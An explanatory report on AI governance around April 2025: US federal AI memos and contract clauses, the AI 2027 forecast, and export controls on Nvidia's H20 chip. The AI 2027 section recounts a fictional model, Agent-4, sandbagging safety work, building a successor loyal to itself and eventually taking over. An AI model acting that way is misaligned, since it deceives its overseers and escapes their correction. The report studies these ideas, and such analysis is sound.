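# AI governance worldwide in April 2025

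## AI policy at the start of April 2025 and the new US rules for federal agencies

AI governance consists of the laws, government policies and company rules that shape how people build, sell and use artificial intelligence. In April 2025 these were limited and changing fast, above all in the United States. On 20 January President Donald Trump had revoked Joe Biden's October 2023 AI order, which among other things required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. On 23 January Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. It made American dominance in AI the aim of federal policy and called for an action plan within 180 days. It also directed the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office whose memoranda bind federal agencies, to rewrite the rules for the government's own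 AI.

The European Union had chosen to legislate. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, sorts uses of AI by risk, but by April 2025 little of it applied beyond bans on a few practices, such as social scoring. On 9 April the European Commission published the AI Continent Action Plan, which is mostly about expanding computing capacity: at least 13 "AI factories" built around European supercomputers, up to five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each, and a tripling of data-centre capacity within five to seven years. The Commission also promised a help desk for firms trying to comply with the Act.

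That left companies largely to oversee their own frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen developers had promised to publish safety frameworks setting out which dangers they would test for and when they would hold a model back. The promises were voluntary, and a company could revise its framework at any time.

The main dates of the month were:

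- 3 April: OMB issues memoranda M-25-21 and M-25-22, and a small forecasting group publishes the scenario AI 2027.
- 9 April: the Commission publishes its action plan, and the US government tells Nvidia that exports of its H20 chip to China need a licence.
- 15 April: OpenAI revises its safety framework.
- Late April: experts and former OpenAI staff publish a letter asking two state attorneys general to stop the company's restructuring.

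### M-25-21 and high-impact AI

OMB Director Russell Vought signed both memoranda. M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), governs how agencies use AI, and M-25-22 governs how they buy it.

Much of M-25-21 is meant to speed up the adoption of AI. Agencies must remove unnecessary internal requirements, share code and data with each other, and publish strategies for using more AI. Each must also have a Chief AI Officer, who keeps an inventory of the agency's AI uses. The same officer promotes AI within the agency and is the main internal check on it, responsible for tracking the risky uses.

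The safeguards apply only to "high-impact AI". Vought defines this as AI whose output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on civil rights, civil liberties or privacy; access to education, housing, credit, employment and similar programmes; access to critical government services; human health and safety; critical infrastructure or public safety; or strategic assets, including classified information. The label depends on how the AI is used, so a chatbot that drafts a newsletter is not high-impact, but the same chatbot is if its answers determine who receives a benefit. Having a person sign off on the decision does not by itself exempt a use.

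Vought adds to this definition fifteen purposes for which AI is presumed to be high-impact. They include medical diagnosis, crime forecasting, biometric identification of people in public places, risk assessments of visa and asylum applicants, eligibility for benefits, federal hiring and firing, the movement of robots and vehicles, and the removal of protected speech. Under one passage, AI used for these purposes is automatically presumed high-impact, but under another the presumption covers only AI that already "serves as a principal basis" for a decision. With the second wording, the list establishes that a decision matters but leaves open whether the AI's part in it does, and much of the later argument is about the AI's part.

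For each high-impact use, an agency must carry out seven minimum practices:

1. Test the tool before deployment. An agency that cannot see the code or the model must query the service and study its outputs, or send test data to the vendor.
2. Write an impact assessment covering purpose, expected benefit, data quality, costs and effects on privacy and civil rights. A reviewer inside the agency who took no part in development must comment on it, and a named official must sign to accept the risk.
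3. Monitor performance and harmful effects after deployment.
4. Train the people who operate the tool and act on its output.
5. Keep suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe.
6. Give people whom a decision harms a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate".
7. Let users and the public send feedback, again where appropriate.

An agency must stop any use that does not meet these practices. The memo's timetable ran for a year. Its "large agencies" are the roughly two dozen covered by the Chief Financial Officers Act.

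| Time after issue | Date | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 2 June 2025 | Every agency has a Chief AI Officer |
| 90 days | 2 July 2025 | Large agencies convene AI governance boards; OMB convenes a council of Chief AI Officers |
| 180 days | 30 September 2025 | Large agencies publish AI strategies; all agencies publish compliance plans |
| 270 days | 29 December 2025 | Agencies update their internal policies and adopt one for generative AI |
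| 365 days | 3 April 2026 | Agencies document the seven practices and publish summaries of waivers and determinations |

Agencies can lawfully avoid the seven practices in several ways. A pilot is exempt if it is small and short, the Chief AI Officer certifies it, and people can opt in or out where possible. The Chief AI Officer may also waive a practice for a particular system by finding in writing that compliance would increase overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer must renew that finding every year and report it to OMB within 30 days. An agency may also determine in writing that a use on the presumed list does not meet the definition. It notifies its own Chief AI Officer and gives OMB the determination only if OMB asks for it. The memo does not cover AI that forms part of a national security system, and intelligence agencies need not follow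 the seven practices.

### How much of the Biden memo survived

M-25-21 replaced M-24-10, which OMB had issued in March 2024. The older memo had two overlapping categories, "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI, each with its own list of uses presumed to fall under it, and it imposed extra requirements on rights-impacting AI. Vought merged the two categories into one. But Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, told FedScoop that the new memo kept most of the old risk practices.

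M-25-21 takes many of its rules and procedures from M-24-10, including the phrase "principal basis", the impact assessment, testing, monitoring, the Chief AI Officer and the two grounds for a waiver. It keeps fewer of the protections for people affected by AI decisions. Under M-24-10, agencies using rights-impacting AI had to tell individuals when it had meaningfully influenced a decision against them, offer an opt-out where practicable, consult affected communities, and look for and reduce algorithmic discrimination. M-25-21 keeps the appeal process and a weaker form of consultation, and asks agencies to describe how they will mitigate effects such as unlawful discrimination. But it contains no general duty to notify people, and those who do not know that AI played a part in a decision will find it harder to appeal.

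Two other changes favour the agencies. M-25-21 exempts limited pilots, which M-24-10 had encouraged as a way of testing, from the minimum practices. It also moves the deadline for those practices from 1 December 2024 to 3 April 2026, giving agencies sixteen more months for largely the same work.

### The deadline of April 2026

The documents due in September 2025 gave an early sign of trouble. FedScoop reporters found about 20 compliance plans and 14 strategies across 22 agencies, but found neither document for nine of the large agencies (*Here's how federal agencies say they're tackling AI use under Trump*, 2025). Most of the plans described a waiver procedure, but no agency confirmed granting a waiver.

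After the main deadline passed, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done. Its article, *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, reports that some provided full inventories and others did not respond. The Department of Veterans Affairs reported the most work. It filled in all nine compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses, including tools that help review colonoscopies and breast exams, and it retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. The Labor Department reported full compliance for its one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information from documents. NASA also said its one high-impact use was compliant, although its own inventory listed the independent review as incomplete.

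Other agencies relabelled tools as not high-impact. The Energy Department did this with its two deployed high-impact uses, Microsoft's Copilot Studio and Copilot for Microsoft 365 at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. That may well be correct, since a general office assistant need not be the basis of any decision, but the department did not answer FedScoop's questions, so its reasons are unknown. The Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records system. Formal waivers stayed rare. FedScoop found one in use, at Los Alamos National Laboratory, for a search tool that the Energy Department did not class as high-impact.

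The departments of Transportation, Commerce, Justice, Health and Human Services, and Homeland Security neither answered nor published an update. Homeland Security's silence drew the most attention because of Mobile Fortify, an app its agents use to photograph people and check their identity against a biometric database. By then, the department had been in a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, did not accept that as an excuse, because "people knew this deadline was coming up". Anex-Ries similarly said that agencies had been working on these practices since March 2024. The Environmental Protection Agency described its remaining work as routine verification across its offices.

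A department that posted no web page about the practices may still have followed them, because Vought required agencies to document them by the deadline and be ready to report them to OMB, but not to post each one that day. Agencies fill in the inventories themselves, and outsiders cannot tell from a completed field how good the testing was. The inventories do show fairly clearly that relabelling a tool was easier than bringing it into compliance.

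### When is a ranking of job applicants a "principal basis"?

Suppose 400 people apply for a federal job. A tool scores each application against the agency's crediting plan, which sets the value of each qualification, and an official certifies the resulting list of applicants. Hiring is among the uses presumed to be high-impact, so the agency must treat the tool as high-impact unless it documents a reason not to.

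In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, explained when an AI score counts as a principal basis for a hiring decision. Its director, Kupor (2026), in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, tells agencies to ask what "in fact supplies the justification" for the decision. In OPM's view, a score is typically not a principal basis if it traces back to the crediting plan and the applicant's own answers, and the official can check how it was derived and defend the result from the underlying record. In that case, the plan and the application justify the decision. If the official cannot review the derivation, the score itself is the justification, and the seven practices apply no matter who signed. Likewise, an official who only restates an AI tool's rationale for a recommendation has not made an independent decision.

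This is a test of whether a decision can be justified, which may not match how much the tool influenced it. Suppose the official reads the top 20 files closely and never opens the other 380. In practice, the tool's scores have ruled out those 380 applicants. Under Kupor's test, however, this use may still fall outside the category if someone could trace and certify their scores, a review he allows "in summary form". For résumé screening, he does ask for sampling and quality checks, with particular attention to decisions that would remove an applicant.

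M-25-21 gives some support to each side. In a footnote, Vought accepts that AI can be part of a high-impact process without its output being a principal basis for the result, which helps OPM. But he wrote "a principal basis", and a decision can have more than one. Kupor asks whether the official's judgment "rather than the AI output" supplied the justification, as if only one of them could. His question is closer to a footnote in M-25-22, which restates the definition with "the primary basis" instead of "a principal basis". The difference looks like a drafting slip, but it could decide the case of the 400 applicants.

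OPM wanted to speed up hiring. Its *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*, a post published with the memo, put the average time to hire at 87 days and described other agencies as "overly cautious" about the high-impact standard. Anex-Ries welcomed the clear instructions but objected to the result, as Madison Alder reported in FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). Anex-Ries argued that a tool that summarises and recommends candidates will "pretty logically" influence who gets the job, yet would still escape the safeguards. The objection is strong because agencies can still use a high-impact tool if they meet requirements such as testing and monitoring, as Kupor himself reminds them.

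Kupor presents the memo as OPM's opinion, formed in consultation with OMB, and says M-25-21 takes precedence wherever the two conflict. Agencies must still document each determination and comply with the law on veterans' preference, disability access and privacy.

### M-25-22 and the terms on which agencies buy AI

An agency that buys AI relies on the contract for the access it needs to test and monitor the system. Vought's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22, 2025) therefore requires contracts where a high-impact use is likely to ensure compliance with the seven practices. It applies to contracts whose solicitations are issued on or after 30 September 2025, 180 days after the memo, and to older contracts renewed after that date.

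Under its best-known provision, agencies are to "maximize" their use of AI developed and produced in the United States, but Vought sets no quota or price margin and does not explain how to classify a product with foreign components. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs much of the government's central purchasing, did not resolve that question when it drafted a standard clause in March 2026. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) cites M-25-22 and defines American AI systems as those developed and produced in the United States.

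The terms on data and competition are firmer. Contracts must permanently bar vendors from using an agency's non-public inputs, or the outputs it receives, to train publicly or commercially available AI without the agency's explicit consent. They must also guard against vendor lock-in, where switching suppliers becomes too expensive. Protections can include knowledge transfer to the agency, portable data and models, rights to code written under the contract, and transparent pricing. An agency that runs its own evaluation must use test data it has defined itself, and the vendor should not have access to that data.

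Common commercial products are exempt. An agency considers whether the product is widely available to the public and whether it has substantial purposes other than AI. An ordinary word processor that suggests text would probably qualify, but one that people buy mainly for its AI would not. This distinction was workable in April 2025, but it becomes harder to make as software makers build AI assistants into more of their products.

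Both memos still appear to be in force in December 2026, and OMB has added to them. In December 2025 it issued M-26-04, which carries out a July 2025 executive order against what Trump called "woke AI". Agencies must write two "unbiased AI principles" into contracts for large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots. "Truth-seeking" means that a model should answer accurately and admit uncertainty, and "ideological neutrality" means that developers should not build partisan judgments into it. Agencies must also collect documentation from vendors, such as acceptable-use policies and summaries of how a model works.

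GSA had to turn these principles into contract language, which took three attempts. Its March 2026 draft would have barred an AI system from refusing a government request because of the vendor's own policies. GSA dropped that term in June, as the law firm Wiley noted in *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause*. The final text, issued at the end of September, no longer contained most of the language about unbiased principles, according to Will (2026) in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. Instead, a contractor must make "reasonable efforts" to have its model answer factual questions accurately and objectively, and the model must acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete.

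The government kept wide powers, however. It may run automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses, and it may suspend a model at any time. Vendors promise less than under the earlier drafts, but the standard they have to meet is less clear to them. A vendor must report within seven days any material change that makes a model markedly more biased, less safe or less accurate. It must also report material violations of the clause within 72 hours, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

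Industry won several points. The clause covers AI that the government buys, not tools that contractors use internally. It applies to subcontractors only if they handle government data, as Nvidia had asked. If GSA ends an order for cause, the contractor's liability for decommissioning costs is capped at 25% of the order's value. Prime contractors do not have to apply the foreign-control rules to suppliers of fully open models, which have public code, training data and weights (the numerical parameters that determine a model's output). This exemption does not cover models with only public weights, which include most of the well-known "open" models.

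*'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) reported that companies and lawyers who had commented on the drafts were relieved but still worried about how the clause would work in practice. The two principles remain, and on 23 October *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) described new instructions to defence acquisition leaders in support of both. GSA's clause took effect on 19 October as a "class deviation", a departure from the agency's normal regulations that needs no prior rulemaking. It stands until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rule, and in October the agency had not set a date for the rule.

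## AI 2027, the forecast published on 3 April

The AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit, published *AI 2027* on the day OMB issued its two memos. The forecast is a month-by-month story of how AI companies might automate their own research. In it, a company announces AGI in July 2027 and, in the faster of two endings, has superintelligence by December. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches or exceeds people at most valuable intellectual work. Superintelligence means AI far better than the best humans at every intellectual task.

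Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean wrote AI 2027, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote it in a livelier style. Kokotajlo had worked on forecasting at OpenAI and left in 2024, partly because he lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly. Lifland was a leading competitive forecaster, Larsen had founded an AI policy group, and Dean was a Harvard student specialising in AI chips.

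Kokotajlo already had an audience because of his 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like*. More than a year before ChatGPT, he predicted models that reason step by step, training runs costing $100 million and sweeping US controls on chip exports. But he expected the chip controls in mid-2024, well over a year after they were actually imposed, and predicted a rise in AI propaganda that had not happened. Alexander emphasized this record in *Introducing AI 2027*, the post announcing the sequel on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. One good forecast is weak evidence of skill, but few other people had made one.

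For 2025 and 2026, *AI 2027* mostly extends existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. For later years it relies more on judgment, because AI would by then be changing the trends. The team wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started again. They also drew on comments from over 100 people and on about 25 tabletop exercises. The AI Futures Project's *About Us* page offers outside groups a four-hour version of the exercise for 8 to 14 people. It begins in April 2027, when a US company has just built a "superhuman coder" and China has stolen it. A superhuman coder can do any coding task that the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply.

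### How the scenario unfolds

The story follows a fictional US company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. In 2025 AI agents are impressive but unreliable. OpenBrain focuses on making them good at AI research, and by early 2026 its model Agent-1 has sped up the company's algorithmic progress by 50%. AI 2027 calls this an "AI R&D progress multiplier" of 1.5, meaning that OpenBrain makes as much progress on algorithms in one week with AI as it would in 1.5 weeks without it.

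| Date in the scenario | OpenBrain's main system | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3, a superhuman coder | 4 |
| June 2027 | Agent-3 | 10 |
| August 2027 | Agent-3 | 25 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4, better than any human at AI research | 50 |

The multiplier covers better algorithms but not additional computing power, and AI 2027 assumes that each normally supplies about half of AI progress. In June 2027 algorithms improve ten times as fast as usual, while computing power grows at its normal rate. Overall progress is therefore 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5 times the usual speed, which AI 2027 rounds to about 5. The multiplier accounts for the time experiments take, which is why 200,000 copies of Agent-3, equal to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times human speed, raise it only to 4. A high multiplier also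 cannot last forever. If human researchers would have reached physical limits after ten years, a multiplier of 100 would reach them in about 36 days.

In the scenario, China steals Agent-2's weights in February 2027, copying them in small pieces from about 25 servers in under two hours. The theft lets DeepCent speed up its own research, and OpenBrain never again has a comfortable lead.

The other danger comes from how OpenBrain trains its systems. It rewards them for succeeding at difficult tasks, and for honesty only where it can check the answers. Agent-4 ends up with goals that differ from the ones its makers wrote down, and it sets out to build a successor loyal to itself. Researchers become suspicious when adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 improves some of their safety work, as though the model had been doing that work badly on purpose. Tools that read its internal activity also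 raise alarms, but they have given false alarms before.

In October 2027 a whistleblower leaks the researchers' memo, and a new committee of company leaders and government officials must choose whether to keep using Agent-4. In the "race" ending they keep using it with superficial fixes. Agent-4 designs its successor, governments hand over more and more control, and in 2030 the AI kills nearly everyone. In the "slowdown" ending they shut Agent-4 down and build systems whose reasoning people can read. A very small group around OpenBrain and the White House keeps control of superintelligence. The race ending was written first, as the more plausible one, and AI 2027 does not recommend the slowdown ending as a plan.

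### Who decides, and what they know

For most of the story, OpenBrain's executives make the important decisions. The company keeps its best systems for its own research, so only its leaders, the team involved, a few dozen US officials and some Chinese spies know what Agent-2 can do. OpenBrain has promised to share models with Britain's AI safety institute before deployment, but it defines deployment as external release, so Britain learns nothing about Agent-2. OMB's new memos would not have helped, since they cover only the AI that agencies use or buy.

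In the scenario, the President considers nationalising OpenBrain after seeing Agent-2, but follows tech industry advisers who oppose it. By August, officials are tightening chip export controls and drafting plans to seize rival companies' data centres for OpenBrain and to bomb Chinese data centres. China has 10% of the world's AI computing power against 70% for US companies, so it has good reason to want an arms control treaty. American diplomats show little interest because the US government would rather extend its lead.

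The same rivalry shapes the argument over Agent-4. The evidence against the model is circumstantial, and a pause would give up OpenBrain's two-month lead over DeepCent. By the time officials gain a formal share in the decision, they depend on OpenBrain for their information, and OpenBrain depends on Agent-4 for much of its research and its cybersecurity. This dependence is the scenario's most useful point about governance, and the point would hold even if the dates were wrong by a decade.

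### What the authors predicted

AI 2027 has a title that misled many readers. Its authors thought 2027 was the single most likely year for AGI, but their medians, the dates they thought AGI was equally likely to arrive before or after, were later. By the time of publication, Kokotajlo's median for an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, was 2028. Alexander and others had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s, and Alexander suggested reading the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario. The medians were later than the most likely year because projects can run years late but only months early, so a story that takes the most likely next step every time will usually finish ahead of the median.

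The team forecast when a superhuman coder would arrive in two ways. The first extends the trend in AI's "time horizon", the length of coding task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given reliability. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures this horizon, which had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months since. *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders AI 2027* describes the second method, which starts from the date when AI is expected to master RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and adds time for the gaps between those tasks and real work.

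The AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) gives Lifland's medians from the two methods as 2027 and 2028. After allowing for things outside the models, such as war or recession, he chose 2030. Three professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch used the second method and arrived at 2032. They expected research bottlenecks, commercial incentives and government intervention to slow AI companies down. In *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast*, they also argued that real projects involve more than coding. Even a narrow job such as speeding up one piece of software requires someone to choose an approach, divide the work among a team of agents and put the results together.

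### Two lines of criticism

In June 2025 a pseudonymous blogger published a long critique of the timelines model. Much of it concerned the assumption that time horizons might grow faster than exponentially, with each doubling taking less time than the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less. Infinitely many doublings then fit into 4 ÷ 0.1 = 40 months, so the choice of curve largely determines the forecast date, whether the AI starts with tasks of a minute or an hour.

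Lifland accepted some of the criticisms and agreed to change the write-up. The team had already produced revised models in May, which moved his two medians to 2029 and 2030, and it later corrected a wrongly generated graph on the scenario's website. The main disagreement, over the shape of the curve, remained unsettled, and in August 2026 Lifland and two colleagues still listed it among the method's "huge weaknesses".

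Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor took a fundamentally different view in their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published on 15 April 2025. They compared AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the world because people had to build useful products, learn to use them and reorganise their work. They doubted that "superintelligence" was a helpful idea and wanted policy to focus on making society resilient to accidents and misuse.

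Most of *AI 2027* takes place inside one company that adopts its own tools immediately, so the slow spread of AI through the economy is a weaker objection to the forecast than it first appears. The main disagreement is over whether AI research can advance rapidly without slow experiments and experience from the outside world. According to Astral Codex Ten, Kokotajlo usually answers that his model already includes these bottlenecks and would predict even faster progress without them. That is true of the multiplier, but it doesn't show that he has made the bottlenecks large enough.

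### How the forecast has held up

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), a self-assessment, gives each numerical prediction a pace, where 1 means that reality moved as fast as the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast. Averaging these within categories and then across categories gives 58% to 66%, which the paper summarizes as "roughly 65%". Averaging the 15 predictions directly gives 75%, but the paper prefers the category method because it keeps the seven predictions about computing power from dominating the result.

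The accuracy of individual predictions varied widely. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, against a prediction of $18 billion. AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached 74.5%. Time horizons grew almost exactly as the timelines model predicted, but at only 66% of the pace in the faulty graph.

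The blog Second Thoughts objected that the measure closest to the scenario's central claim, how much AI speeds up AI research, was at only 17% of the predicted pace. A member of the project replied that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the prediction. Revenue is poor evidence of research speed, though it shows that customers find AI useful. The authors attributed the shortfall to having overestimated the speed-up in early 2025, which made the scenario's starting figure too high.

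Their median forecasts, given in the table, moved later during 2025 and earlier during 2026. From December 2025, the milestone is the "automated coder", the point at which a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to code.

| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 (intelligence explosion) | 2030 (superhuman coder) |
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2030s |
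| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Earlier by a similar amount |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The December change came from a new model, which the AI Futures Project described in *AI Futures Model* (2025). It put full coding automation three to five years later than the old model had, mainly because the team had improved how it modelled AI speeding up AI research. By April 2026, coding agents had improved faster than the team expected (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). Kokotajlo was so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he cut the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one.

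In their August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the speed-up minus 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. Rising from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. His overall median, which also reflected other methods and his own judgment, was earlier, at November 2027. The three also regraded the scenario and estimated that events were moving at 70% to 90% of its pace.

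The largest revision came in November, after METR staff spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic. They estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the researchers found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Lorica (2026) pointed out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the pace estimate also ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included.

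In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was speeding up overall progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7, which would put the company five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Their own model, less than three months old, had put the chance of such a speed-up by November at under 4%. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. A company with such a system would rather keep its AI researchers than a team of the world's best human ones. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who thought some people were overreacting, put the chance of such a system in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

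Much of the evidence behind METR's estimate comes from tasks with clear answers, so, as Lorica noted, it is uncertain how well the findings apply to more complex work. AI can speed up a laboratory by writing code and running experiments while people still supply the best ideas, and the scenario describes such a period in early 2027. But the forecast of a superhuman researcher next year also requires AI to learn to choose and invent research directions, and results on tasks with clear answers are weak evidence that it will.

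### Readers in government

The clearest evidence that the scenario reached senior policymakers is Vice President JD Vance's statement to Ross Douthat of *The New York Times* in May 2025 that he had read Kokotajlo's paper. Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause too, which is roughly the argument that prevails in the scenario's race ending.

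Congressional staffers have taken part in the tabletop exercise. On 30 September 2026, Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley. *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026) reproduces his spoken statement, which does not mention *AI 2027* but contains the same argument about companies that hand their research to AI and lose the ability to check it. He asked for much greater transparency about AI companies and proposed that OpenAI and Anthropic cut the share of their computing power that goes to AI research from around half to, for example, 10%.

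## The licence requirement for Nvidia's H20 chip and China's response

In *AI 2027*, a shortage of advanced chips holds China back. The US has used export controls to try to create such a shortage since 2022. Six days after the scenario came out, the US government extended these controls to the H20, the most powerful AI chip that Nvidia could still sell in China. Nvidia, a Californian company, designs most of the processors that companies use to train and run AI models.

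### How the H20 stayed under the limits

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that licenses exports, first restricted AI chips in October 2022. A chip needed a licence for China if both its computing speed and the speed of its links to other chips exceeded set limits. Nvidia slowed only the links and sold the resulting chips in China as the A800 and H800. In October 2023 BIS dropped the limit on links and controlled computing speed more tightly. Nvidia responded with the H20, which has fast links and fast memory but a much lower computing speed.

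BIS measures computing speed as total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation. Nvidia's published speeds for 16-bit operations are 148 trillion a second for the H20 and about 989 trillion for the H100, its leading chip of 2023. The H20's TPP is therefore 148 × 16 = 2,368, and the H100's is 989 × 16 = 15,824.

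The 2023 rule controls every data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more. Below that, control also depends on performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. BIS controls chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 if their density is at least 1.6, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if their density is at least 3.2. The H20 has a TPP of 2,368 and an area of about 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 2.9, which is below the 3.2 limit. If its TPP had been 32 points higher, the 1.6 limit would have applied and the chip would have been controlled.

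| | H20 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Total processing performance | 2,368 | 15,824 |
| Performance density | 2.9 | 19.4 |
| Memory | 96 GB | 80 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 4.0 TB per second | 3.35 TB per second |

The H20 has more memory bandwidth than the H100, meaning it can read its memory faster, and this matters most for running models. A language model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's weights. Both chips do the arithmetic much faster than they can read the weights, so reading speed limits how fast they can write for a single user. For a model with 70 billion weights of one byte each, reading all 70 GB takes 17.5 milliseconds on an H20 and 21 on an H100, so the H20 can write at most 57 tokens a second and the H100 at most 48.

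During training, a model processes thousands of tokens together and uses each weight thousands of times each time the chip reads it from memory. Training speed is then limited by arithmetic, and one H100 does the work of nearly seven H20s. Serving many users at once has a similar effect. In the example above, the H100 overtakes the H20 at about 44 simultaneous users. With long conversations it takes somewhat more users, because the chip must also read each user's stored context from memory.

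### The notice of April 2025

The US government told Nvidia on 9 April that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China, and on 14 April that the requirement would last indefinitely. Nvidia disclosed both messages on 15 April and warned investors of a charge of up to about $5.5 billion for unsold stock and purchase commitments. According to Data Center Dynamics, news reports earlier that week had suggested that the administration had dropped the plan to require a licence after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, attended a dinner at Trump's Mar-a-Lago club.

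The requirement covered the H20 and any other Nvidia chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth (the speed of its links to other chips) or a combination of the two. Nvidia could not avoid it by reducing the chip's computing speed again, because the government was now restricting bandwidth, the H20's strength. The notice applied to China, including Hong Kong and Macau, and to the other countries in the regulations' "D:5" group, which are under a US arms embargo, such as Iran, North Korea and Russia (heise online, *Nvidia faces billions in costs due to new US rules*). It also applied to companies headquartered in any of these places. AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, faced the same requirement for its MI308 chip and later reported about $800 million in charges (AMD, 2025).

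The government said it imposed the requirement because the chips might be used in a Chinese supercomputer or diverted to one. Since 2022 BIS has restricted exports for Chinese supercomputers above a certain size, even when the chips themselves need no licence. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, argued that Tencent had already put H20s into a facility for training a large model, probably in breach of that restriction. It thought DeepSeek's supercomputer was probably in breach too, according to Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*.

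BIS imposed the requirement without publishing a rule. Its regulations let it notify an individual company, through an "is informed" letter, that certain exports need a licence. The letter takes effect immediately, binds only the company that receives it, and requires no public comment. BIS had stopped sales of the H100 in the same way in August 2022, but it published a general rule within six weeks. It published no such rule for the H20 before the government changed its mind in July, so most of what the public knows about the requirement comes from the companies' filings.

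### China in April 2025

The notice came during a trade war. On 4 April, China had answered new US tariffs with export controls on seven rare-earth metals, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. Huang flew to Beijing on 17 April and told his hosts that Nvidia hoped to keep working with China (Tam and Tam, 2025, *Nvidia CEO visits Beijing after U.S. bars chip sales to China*).

The month's most authoritative statement of Chinese AI policy came on 25 April, when the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, held a study session on AI. After a lecture by Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University, President Xi Jinping called for self-reliance and told officials to concentrate national resources on advanced chips and basic software. He also described AI's risks as unprecedented and asked for faster work on laws and ethical rules, and for systems to monitor the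 technology, warn of risks and respond to emergencies.

Xi set no budget or deadline, and China had been pursuing self-sufficiency in chips for at least a decade. But his instructions help explain why Beijing later turned down American chips that its companies wanted. The internet regulator acted on safety within days, announcing a three-month campaign on 30 April against the misuse of AI, including unregistered AI services, impersonation and AI-written rumours.

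### The reversal, and Beijing's refusal

Nvidia (2025) put the actual charge at $4.5 billion, $1 billion less than it had feared. It had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the requirement took effect. In June, Huang told CNN that the company would leave China out of its forecasts, as Fortune (2025) reported.

In July the US government promised to grant the licences after all, and Nvidia said it would resume sales. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the decision to a deal on rare-earth magnets. In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from H20 and MI308 sales in China. Lawyers questioned whether this was legal, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the export control statute forbids fees for licence applications.

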